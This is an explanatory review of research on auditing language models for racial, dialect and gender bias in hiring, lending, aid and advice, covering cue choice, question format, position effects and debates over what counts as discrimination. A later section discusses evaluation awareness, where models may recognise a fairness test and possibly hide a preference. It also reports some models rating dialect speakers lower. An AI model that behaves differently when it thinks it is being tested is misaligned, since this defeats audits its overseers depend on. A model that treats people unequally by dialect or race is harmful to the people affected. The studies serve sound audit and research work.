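Hofmann and colleagues also considered whether the models were biased against nonstandard English in general. They ran the test with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the stereotypes.

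The models describe Black people favorably but speakers of the dialect unfavorably, a contrast the researchers attribute to how developers train models. GPT-3.5 learned from human feedback, while its predecessor GPT-3 did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for Black people improved from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while those for speakers of the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This is only one pair of models, but the explanation is plausible because the common training sets had no examples teaching a model to treat the two dialects alike.

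### Rating two dialects side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs to test whether the bias grows when a model sees both versions of a tweet at once, as it might when comparing candidates for a shortlist. LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 each rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, which formed six pairs of opposites such as intelligence and stupidity, or politeness and rudeness. Each model repeated its ratings five times, and the researchers used the most common one.

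Kondapally and colleagues measured the bias for each trait as

*d* = average difference between the two ratings / standard deviation of the differences.

When the models rated the tweets separately, they favored standard English on nearly every trait. The effect was largest for traits like articulation (0.59 to 0.69, depending on the model) and smallest for determination (below 0.2). When DeepSeek rated the tweets side by side, its effect sizes grew by an average of 52%, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 rose from eight to eleven out of twelve. For the other two models, the gap between their ratings of the two dialects also widened on most traits. However, some other versions of LLaMA showed weaker side-by-side effects than LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the amplification may not be general.

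The 52% is the increase in *d*, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it doesn't mean that the ratings moved 52% further apart. Suppose standard English gets 0.3 points more on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, which makes *d* 0.5. If seeing both tweets only made the model more consistent, so that the standard deviation fell to 0.4, *d* would rise to 0.75 with the same average difference. The average size of the differences, ignoring their direction, also increased, so greater consistency can't be the whole explanation.

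It's also unclear how much of this is prejudice about people. The models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, and the largest effects were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe writing. If the workers who translated the tweets made them more formal, a model could reasonably rate the translations as more sophisticated, but the added formality would be a poor reason to rate the originals as more stupid or lazy.

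Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in worsened the bias in side-by-side comparisons for DeepSeek and the small GPT-4. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models' prejudice is hidden when race is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues had asked about Black people, not their dialect, and a model might have learned to praise Black people while remaining biased against their dialect.

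Kondapally and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by training LLaMA to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard English version. The training reduced the bias for about half of the twelve traits when LLaMA rated the tweets separately, but increased it for eight when LLaMA saw the two versions side by side. A developer who checked only the separate ratings would have overestimated how well the training worked.

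### Four cues for the same group

Hofmann and colleagues' contrast between dialect and direct questions suggests that a test's result may depend on which cue the tester picks. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) examined this with 14.8 million prompts asking for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. The model had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar amount. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

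The models were GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, an open model whose training data are public. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2. Tonneau and colleagues signaled the user's race in four ways:

- **Name.** A note before the question gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists with little overlap.
- **Dialect.** A language model translated the question into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
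- **Dialog history.** An earlier conversation between a model and a real Black or white user came before the question.
- **Stated identity.** A note said, for example, that the user was a Black male.

To find out whether the cues had the same effect, they followed three steps:

1. For each question, they subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with the cue. The result is the shift that the cue caused.
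2. They listed the shifts for all the questions, with a separate list for each cue and group.
3. They calculated the correlation between pairs of lists. It is 1 if two cues change the answers in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

| Lists compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different cues | 0.66 |
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
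| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialog history and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The kind of cue affected the pattern of answers more than the user's race did. A note with a Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as a note with a white name, presumably because much of the change came from adding any name.

A correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the models treated Black and white users equally. Suppose the shifts on three questions are 2, 5 and 8 for white users and −1, 2 and 5 for Black users. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the shift for Black users is 3 lower on every question.

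The figure for dialect may also be too low. Each question had 100 Black names from every list but only one dialect version, so averaging removed much more of the random variation from the name results. Dialect accounts for only 14,440 of the 14.8 million prompts. If half the variation in the dialect shifts were random, a perfectly measured cue with identical effects would correlate with them at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). An opposite error may partly offset this. Every shift is calculated by subtracting the same set of no-cue answers, so random variation in those answers makes all the lists look more alike.

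### How often one cue gives the wrong direction

Tonneau and colleagues then compared the answers to Black and white users directly for each of the nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave opposite results, one favoring Black users and the other white users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

For each combination, they used the direction that most cues agreed on as the reference. A test with a single cue would have contradicted it in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine race combinations and dialog history in five, while names rarely did.

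The 32.4% is worse than it sounds, because even random directions would often agree with the majority. If each cue's direction were a coin toss, about 20% of results would contradict the majority with four cues (leaving out ties), and about 34% would with seven, the number of cues if each name list and each collection of dialogs counts separately. The direction of a gap under one cue was therefore a poor guide to its direction under another.

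The majority may also be wrong. Names produced almost no racial difference on average, so the direction of that difference may mean little, and dialect may have revealed a bias that names were too weak a signal to expose.

### Why the cues disagree

One explanation is that some cues signal race much more strongly than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often the models recognized a Black user.

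| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Dialog history | under 2% | under 2% |

A large bias can look small when the signal of identity is weak. On the same salary question, GPT-5.2 recommended about $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was white. If a name leads to that guess only one time in five, and the model reacts only when it makes the guess, the average gap between names will be about $250.

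This may be a problem for the many tests that rely on names, though hiring tests usually include surnames, which may strengthen the signal. A model's stated guess is also an imperfect measure of what it has inferred. GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown" when a prompt had no cue, and it might do the same when it has made a tentative inference that still affects its advice.

The other explanation is that the cues change more about a prompt than the user's implied race. The dialog histories made prompts longer and more complex, while the dialect made them simpler, and in all nine combinations the prompt's reading level helped predict the answer. The clearest case is OLMo2, which never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, even though dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. OLMo2 seems to have responded to the language itself rather than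 to race.

Names carry other information too. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small, older models which of two names better fit a sentence. A name's gender, apparent age and popularity all affected the choice more than its race did. This ranking partly reflects the sentences used, which included one about a 45th birthday and another about starting high school. Still, the result shows that a tester who swaps a Black name for a white one should check that both suggest the same age.

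Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues, reporting the result for each, and checking how strongly the model associates each one with the group. More realistic cues tend to be harder to interpret. Few applicants would state their identity in a cover letter, but adding such a label changes little else in the text. Dialect is a natural part of how people write, but it changes every sentence. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the cues may not measure a single underlying response to race. Legal scholars and philosophers had already raised a similar doubt about tests of human discrimination.

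### Whether race can change on its own

A matched pair seems to answer the question that opens the National Research Council's *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* (2004): what would have happened to a nonwhite person who had been white? Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it can't. (The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white makeup and gets a free newspaper.)

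Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view that slavery, segregation and immigration law created races as social categories. On this view, being Black in America is partly a matter of schools, neighborhoods and how other people respond, not a physical trait like having freckles. But to measure the effect of one thing, an experiment has to change it and keep everything else the same. If those social facts are part of race, nobody can change a person's race while keeping those facts the same. She compares this to asking what difference it makes to be Germany instead of Uruguay, after removing history, language and institutions.

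The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin had proposed getting around the problem by changing the race an employer perceives, since a researcher can't change an applicant's actual race. Kohler-Hausmann replies that perceived race has the same problem, because people interpret other facts in light of race. Suppose a Black name and a white name appear on two résumés that each list a high school diploma. An employer who knows about segregated and neglected schools may assume that the Black applicant's diploma is worth less. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly white school on both résumés, but then the Black applicant becomes unusual in a way that the white one isn't.

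Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this to prosecutors. Suppose two files show that a Black man and a white man were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor will expect a Black man to be there but may wonder what the white man was doing. Giving both files the same location therefore matches where the men were arrested but not how unusual their presence there seems.

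Neither scholar wants researchers to abandon these tests. Kohler-Hausmann thinks they can provide compelling evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the tests isolate race. Researchers therefore need to say which differences a decision-maker may fairly consider, and defend that choice.

### The reply that a test changes a signal

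Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the usual interpretation of name-swapping tests. A tester who swaps names changes a signal from which an employer can infer race, not the applicant's race itself. A name usually carries information about race because parents of different races tend to choose different names. The tester breaks that link by assigning the name at random, but the employer doesn't know this and treats the name as informative. We don't need to settle what race is to ask whether the employer reacts to the signal, so the test makes sense even if race is a social construct.

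Disparate treatment seems to depend on perceived race. An employer who rejects an applicant for being Black acts on the race they believe the applicant to be, whatever race consists of. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree that disparate treatment is simply the effect of perceived race, because some responses to what people perceive might be fair.

Weinberger concedes that deciding whether something is a signal for race takes social knowledge and moral judgment. He also limits his defense mainly to cases where someone detects a person's race and considers redlining more complicated.

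The reply works if the claim is only that changing this name changes this decision. But the critics are right that calling the result unfair requires a further argument.

### What each view makes of the same result

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption that he finds on both sides of the wider debate, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. An invented example shows how his view differs from the other two. Suppose a screening model accepts applicants at these rates:

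| Résumé | White name | Black name |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 70% |
| Weak | 20% | 30% |

A matched-pair test would find a gap of 10 points favoring Black applicants, the direction that most of the recent hiring tests found.

On Weinberger's account, the model is reacting to a signal for race. If the names carry no other relevant information, this is good evidence that it discriminates against white applicants.

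Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that applicants with identical résumés can still differ. Someone who faced discrimination at school and in earlier jobs may have had a harder time building a strong record, so the same record could be a sign of greater ability. People who think it's fair for an employer to take this into account won't see the 10-point gap as discrimination, while people who think an employer should judge only the record will. Measuring the gap doesn't show which view is right.

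Leavitt would ask which effect the tester wants to know. Suppose 70% of white applicants have strong résumés but only 40% of Black applicants do. If the résumés vary with race as they do among real applicants, the model accepts 48% of white applicants (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%) and 46% of Black applicants (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%). Leavitt calls this 2-point gap favoring white applicants the within-race effect. The same four acceptance rates give an all-else-equal effect of 10 points favoring Black applicants.

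He counts both as effects of race because membership in a racial group depends on descent, or presumed descent, and so doesn't change with a person's other traits. A white man arrested in Brownsville may be unexpected, but he is still white. A researcher can therefore pair either race with any set of traits and choose which pairs to compare. When Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on political campaigns, Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates by the within-race measure but showed no preference when all else was equal.

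The within-race effect includes disadvantages that arose before anyone applied, so it is closer to disparate impact than disparate treatment. An employer could fairly object to being blamed for all of it. But a tester who reports only the 10 points might give the impression that Black applicants do better under this system, when slightly fewer of them get through.

These disagreements affect whether a reaction to dialect counts as racial discrimination. OLMo2 gave different advice to users who wrote in African American English, but it never predicted that they were Black. If racial discrimination requires reacting to a signal for race, OLMo2 may not have discriminated by race, although its behavior could still have a disparate impact. Someone who accepts Kohler-Hausmann's account could answer that the dialect is stigmatized because of who speaks it, so penalizing it is racial discrimination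 whatever the model predicts about the user's race. On either view, the purpose of the decision matters. An employer hiring someone to write formal reports has some reason to care about standard English in a cover letter, but a worker's dialect is irrelevant to whether they are legally entitled to overtime pay.

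## Aid requests, question format and models that recognize a test

After choosing a cue, a tester has to decide whether to have the model score applicants one at a time, rank several, or divide money among them. These formats don't always give consistent results. In 2024, Huy Nghiem and colleagues found that two models preferred women when choosing from a group of job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women than for equally qualified men when considering one candidate at a time.

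In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that many of the contradictions between bias audits arise this way. To test this, Lukk gave 14 models the same requests for financial help but varied the task.

### Six hundred requests for help

Lukk wrote 75 short appeals in the style of GoFundMe crowdfunding pages, asking for help with medical bills, rent or education. Each category has five stories, and each story has five versions that explain the person's trouble differently. In one rent story, the person has lost income because their car no longer works. In one version an accident wrecked the car, and in another the person ignored engine trouble. In two more, the person crashed and was caught driving drunk, either with or without counseling afterward. The fifth version gives no cause. Combining the 75 appeals with four racial groups and two genders makes 600 requests. Only the name signals the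 person's race and gender, and Lukk chose names that people rate as similarly competent and hardworking.

The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, along with smaller and open-weight ones. Lukk turned their reasoning off or down to a minimum where possible, so the results describe quick answers from models that are no longer the newest. There were three tasks:

- **Rate.** The model reads one request and scores its priority from 1 to 5.
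- **Rank.** The model reads two, four or five requests and puts them in order, with no ties allowed.
- **Allocate.** The model reads the same group of requests and divides $10,000 among them.

The last two tasks each had a transparent and a disguised test. In the transparent test, the model received requests that differed only in the cue, such as the same rent story under four names. In the disguised test, the stories also differed, so no single prompt looked like a test of bias.

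### How a disguised test isolates the effect of a name

If the white claimant needs a new car and the Black claimant has lost a job, a difference in their awards could come from their stories rather than their race. Lukk solved this by using a grid to assign names and stories across a set of prompts. In the version of the grid below, A to D stand for four stories.

| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
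|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

Across the four prompts, each group gets each story once and each place in the list once. Suppose a model would give $4,000 for story A, $3,000 for B, $2,000 for C and $1,000 for D, but always moves $100 from the Black claimant to the white one. In the first prompt, the white claimant gets $4,100 and the Black claimant $2,900, but that prompt alone doesn't show how much of the $1,200 difference is due to race. Over all four prompts, the white claimants average $2,600 and the Black claimants $2,400. The effects of the stories cancel out, so the remaining $200 difference is due to the names.

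The grid measures an average, so it can hide a bias that appears only with certain stories. A model that penalized Black claimants by $200 in story A and treated them equally in the others would show a gap of only $50.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The direction of the racial difference depended on the task. The table compares each group with white claimants, averaged over the 14 models.

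| Group | Rating, 1 to 5 | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

These differences are small. A penalty of 0.067 places means dropping one place in every fifteen rankings. Only Asian claimants did significantly better in one task and significantly worse in the other, so the reversal does not support a general claim about minorities.

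Comparing candidates side by side seems to reduce bias in people. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that evaluators relied more on group stereotypes when they judged candidates separately, and more on individual performance when they judged them together. An employer can't assume that this also works for a model. Asian claimants did worse in Lukk's side-by-side rankings, and Kondapally and colleagues found that seeing two dialects together made some models more biased.

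In transparent tests, the median model divided money equally in every prompt that varied race or gender, while Grok 4.20 did so in only about a third of the race prompts. In disguised tests, the median model split the money equally in 2% of the race prompts and 28% of the gender prompts. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102.

An equal share among four people is $2,500, so $121 is about 5% of that. The reason for a claimant's trouble mattered much more. Claimants whose trouble came from outside circumstances received $469 more than those who had made a bad choice, and claimants who had started to deal with a stigmatized problem such as drinking received $795 more than those who hadn't.

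Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps, ignoring which group each model favored. The rise from $36 to $121 therefore doesn't show that minorities lost money or that the models had a hidden prejudice against them.

Random variation also raises an average of gap sizes, because that average is zero only if every gap is exactly zero. A model that splits everything equally has no random variation, but once the stories differ, the amounts differ too, and some gap between the groups will remain by chance. Suppose an unbiased model's awards to the white and Black claimants in a prompt differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1,000, after allowing for the stories. Over Lukk's 120 disguised race prompts, the average difference would have a standard error of $1,000/√120, or about $91. Even with no bias, the typical size of the gap would be about 0.8 times that, or $73.

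The $1,000 is invented, so this doesn't show how much of the $121 is noise. A tester could find out with a placebo test, using the same grid with four names from one racial group, labeling them as if they were four groups, and calculating the gap. FairFund-Bench has no placebo test.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They combined Lukk's forty names with invented profiles of job applicants, credit applicants and emergency patients, twelve of each. Five models, including Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked them in groups of four. Unlike Lukk, they allowed ties in the rankings. The study used 40,726 requests.

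The 36 planned comparisons covered three kinds of decision, three tasks and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The main test, chosen before any data were collected, was whether Black job applicants do better when models rate them than when models rank them. The difference between the tasks was 0.01 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

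Black applicants were an odd choice for this test, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Results had reversed only for Asian claimants.

There may well be a small rating advantage for Black applicants, about half as large as the one in the aid requests. Models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones (interval 0.002 to 0.092) and Black credit applicants 0.045 points higher (0.016 to 0.074). In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points. The lending result has a *p*-value of about 0.002, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison, but with 36 comparisons the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.0014 to pass on its own. A small advantage would fit the hiring audits by Gao and colleagues and by Karvonen and Marks, in which most models favored Black candidates.

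The yes-or-no decisions show almost no effect of names. The shortlisting rates for Black and white job applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points. With 600 unrelated decisions for each group, the margin would be about 5.6 points. It is smaller here because changing the name on a profile must almost never have changed a model's answer. That is reassuring about these twelve profiles, but it also suggests that few were close enough to the cutoff for a name to matter.

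### Which ranking penalties the study ruled out

Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring result was too imprecise to rule out a ranking penalty as small as 0.067 places, so they added 600 groups of applicants to the original 150. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. The table shows how sensitive each ranking test was to a difference between Black and white applicants. The last column is calculated from their published standard errors.

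| Decision | Smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time, in places | Chance of detecting a penalty of 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, after the extension | 0.074 | 70% |
| Lending | 0.132 | 30% |
| Triage | 0.232 | 13% |

For hiring, an equivalence test ruled out a penalty of the published size. The data are compatible only with differences of at most 0.052 places in either direction. For lending and triage, the study neither found such a penalty nor ruled one out. If precision improves with the number of groups in the usual way, detecting it reliably would take about four times as many groups of applicants in lending and twelve times as many groups in triage.

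The extended hiring comparison is between Black and white applicants, but the published penalty of 0.067 was for Asian claimants. A small penalty for Asian job applicants is therefore still possible, and Vohra and Ravikiran overstate the result when they say that it bounds any hiring penalty.

### Planting a bias to see whether the test finds it

When a test finds no bias, it may have been unable to detect any. One way to check is to add a bias of known size to the data and rerun the analysis to see whether it detects the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, planted four disparities in their triage rankings.

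| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates grow with the planted disparity, so the analysis works in principle. But the intervals for the two smallest planted disparities include zero, and the disputed penalty of 0.067 lies between those two disparities. A tester who planted only the largest disparity would have got a clear result but learned little about whether the test could settle the dispute.

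Planting a disparity in the rankings checks only whether the analysis can detect one. The check will still succeed if a model's bias never reaches the rankings, whether because the model recognizes the test and changes its answers or because the profiles include no close cases.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own study. They had reworded the rating instructions to see whether the wording mattered, and one new version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, which would have been by far the largest racial effect in the study. But the schedule for this part had assigned weaker applications to the Black names. With the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones assigned to white names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. The main experiment had avoided this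 problem by pairing every name with every profile, but a smaller subsample can easily lose that balance.

### The advantage of being listed first

The order of the applicants affected the rankings about as much as any demographic cue. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than demographics, but its effect is at least similar, and it has nothing to do with merit. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would give people whose surnames begin with A a small but permanent advantage.

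The effect can be larger when the model has to choose one person. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, tested 20 models by having them choose between two people in 24 situations. Being chosen helped the person in half of the situations (such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place) and harmed them in the other half (such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest). In the gender experiment, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when being chosen was helpful.

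The two people had different documents, such as application letters, and each had a name and a stated gender. The model judged each pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. For good outcomes, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. A model that chose the same document both times would choose the woman once and the man once, so the figure can differ from 50% only if some choices followed gender. The share of pairs in which the models chose the woman both times must therefore have been 12.8 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the man both times (twice the 6.4 points above 50%). Removing the gender field but keeping the names lowered the women's share to 54.1%.

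For bad outcomes, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time, which also favors women, but by much less. Rozado found little effect of ethnicity in either kind of decision.

It isn't clear why the models favored women so much less in decisions about layoffs or evictions. They may have learned to favor women when giving rewards but not penalties. But the advantage of being listed first also mostly disappeared in these decisions, and training about gender wouldn't explain that. Gender and position affect the choice most when the documents are about equally good, so both effects would shrink if one employee's file was usually clearly worse in the layoff decisions. A tester could check this by measuring how often the models choose the same document whatever gender and position it is given.

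### When the model may not call a tie

Rozado's models had to choose one person, and Lukk's had to produce a strict order. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested how much forbidding ties matters. They gave nine open-weight models pairs of Australian résumés that were identical except for a short section about community activities and interests, which could suggest a particular ethnic background. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models called a tie at least 94% of the time. When the instructions forbade ties, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and résumés suggesting a minority background were selected at 0.39 times the rate of those suggesting an Anglo background.

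Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious because it vanished when ties were allowed. If those pairs appeared in both orders, a habit of choosing the first résumé can't fully explain the ratio, since it would have benefited each group equally. The models may have had a very slight preference that the forced choice magnified. A model that slightly favors one résumé and can't declare a tie will choose the same one every time, which looks like extreme discrimination even though the same preference would hardly change a score. When the models scored résumés separately, Chen and Xiao found that any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100.

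Whether the forced result matters depends on how an employer uses the model. If the model only scores applicants, a preference of a tenth of a point will rarely affect anyone. If it has to choose one of several equally good candidates for the last place on a shortlist, the same preference could decide who is chosen. A test should therefore follow the real system's rule on whether ties are allowed.

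Forced ordering may also explain part of Lukk's ranking result. Some models gave equal ranks despite the instructions, in 6.8% of transparent race prompts but only 0.06% of disguised ones. In the other transparent prompts, models had to put identical appeals in some order. Vohra and Ravikiran calculated from Lukk's published data that Asian claimants ranked 0.050 places behind white ones in transparent prompts and 0.075 places behind in disguised ones. The penalty was present even when only the names differed, and disguise increased it by half, much less than it increased the gap in money.

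### Whether models recognize a test

Lukk suggests that models divide money equally in transparent tests because they recognize an audit and respond in a socially desirable way. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether they came from a test or from real use. Leading models scored well above chance, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

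Vohra and Ravikiran adapted this method to bias tests. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias". In the other, it answered in its own words. They did this for four kinds of ranking:

| What differed between the four applicants | Tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
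|---|---|---|---|
| Only race (transparent) | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the whole profile (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| The whole profile, with names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The list clearly led the models to the fairness option, since they chose it for 74% of the placebo rankings, which didn't compare racial groups. The answers in the models' own words are more believable, and they suggest that the disguise worked. In those answers, models never described requests with one applicant as fairness tests. Most hiring audits that use matched pairs also show the model one applicant per request, so recognition is mainly a problem for tests that show the applicants side by side.

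The models gave all of these answers after the decision, when asked about the request's purpose. A model may be able to work out that a prompt was a test even if it didn't consider this when it ranked the applicants.

The second row of the table is the strongest evidence against the idea that models conceal a racial preference. Models treated applicants who differed only in a hobby equally as reliably as they did those who differed only in race. Models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the person's trouble, and Lukk had argued from this that equal treatment was specific to race and gender. But the cause, unlike a hobby, is arguably relevant to who deserves help. The simplest explanation for all three results is that models treat people equally when they see no relevant difference between them.

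This doesn't rule out concealment either. The models also called the hobby comparisons fairness tests, so identical applications and a recognizable test always appeared together. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore could not separate their effects. A tie in a transparent comparison is very weak evidence about how the model would treat two applicants who differ in ordinary ways.

### Test-like wording without awareness

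A prompt that resembles a test can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't recognize it as a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six older open-weight models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded which pronouns the models predicted as likely. Some prompts were plain sentences to complete. Others gave an instruction, mentioned gender or did both, as many bias benchmarks do.

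They measured the change in pronouns as

½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|),

where each change is a difference in probability. If "he" falls from 70% to 30%, "they" rises from 10% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the score is 0.4, because 40% of the probability has moved. Most of the models averaged about 0.5. The more test-like prompts consistently made "he" less likely and "they" more likely. When Gao and Kreiss made the topic of gender more obvious in two published benchmarks, the bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

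They don't think this requires awareness of being tested. A model could have learned from its training data that text resembling a bias test usually continues with neutral language. Their prompts also differed in more than how closely they resembled a test, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different question from asking for the first word that comes to mind.

More recent work supports this caution. Some researchers train a simple program to detect awareness in a model's internal activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that such detectors mostly respond to the structured format of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. The evidence that awareness changes behavior is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one experiment in which manipulating awareness changed models' safety-related behavior,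 but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers.

### Whether disguise uncovers a hidden bias

Lukk's results may show that models have racial preferences and suppress them when a test is obvious, but only the $121 gap between racial groups could be evidence of this, and without a placebo nobody knows how much of that gap is chance. The drop in equal splits is not evidence of bias. Lukk points out that a model that follows a principle of equal treatment should apply it whether or not the comparison is obvious, but an unbiased model would also stop splitting the money equally once the stories differed.

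Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture instead that something about the aid materials produced the effect. They ran Lukk's appeals on their own five models and got differences in the published directions, with Asian claimants 0.064 places lower in the rankings and Black claimants 0.193 points higher in the ratings. But both intervals include zero, and two results would match the published directions by chance a quarter of the time, so the evidence supports little more than a conjecture.

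The designs also differ in how closely matched the applicants were, which could explain the disagreement without any special property of aid requests. Lukk's disguised prompts used stories meant to be about equally deserving. Each of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings had one applicant from each of four levels of quality, so merit would have determined most of the order. People and models are both more likely to show a bias in close cases, and Lukk's design had more of them. Irrelevant factors could still affect the hiring, lending and triage rankings, because being listed first made a difference, but there may have been less opportunity for this than in the aid requests.

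Vohra and Ravikiran also never asked their models to divide money, so their null results don't contradict the rise from $36 to $121. The null results are evidence against a general ranking penalty, and that evidence is strongest for Black job applicants.

I find the case for concealment weak, because the models also gave equal treatment across hobbies and the gap in disguised tests has no baseline. A better experiment would ask models to divide a bonus among four employees with different but equally good records. The tester would run the same grid twice, once with names from four racial groups and once with names from only one, and report which group gained. If the first gap were clearly larger than the second and ran in the same direction across many records, the disguised test would have revealed a real preference. To find out whether the model had been hiding it, the tester would still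 need to make the test recognizable while keeping the records different, for instance by telling the model that the prompt is part of a fairness audit.

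## Deployed hiring systems, human reviewers and the law

A bias stress test usually ends when the model answers, but an applicant's chances also depend on what the employer does with that answer. In most companies a person makes the next decision, and they might catch a biased recommendation, pass it on, or add a bias of their own.

### How closely reviewers follow a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how far people follow biased hiring software. They recruited participants online in the United States and analyzed 1,526 screening rounds by 528 people. Each round had three steps:

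1. The participant read a job description and five résumés. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified.
2. In the first round, the participant saw only the résumés. In the other three, which came in random order, labels showed which candidates an AI system supposedly recommended.
3. The participant had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

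The candidates were all men, and their names and group memberships (such as in a Black Student Union) indicated their race. Half of the sixteen jobs were high-status and well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper. Other people had rated the qualified résumés for each job as about equally strong.

The researchers set the recommendations themselves. In one balanced round, they recommended one candidate from each group. For the moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three embedding models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates. For the severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

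The table compares the share of recommendations that favored white candidates with the share of rounds in which participants chose two white candidates and one other.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: software → participants | Low-status jobs: software → participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% (participants only) | 41.4% (participants only) |
| Balanced | 50.0% → 48.8% | 50.0% → 53.7% |
| Moderate, favoring white | 73.7% → 75.0% | 76.5% → 70.4% |
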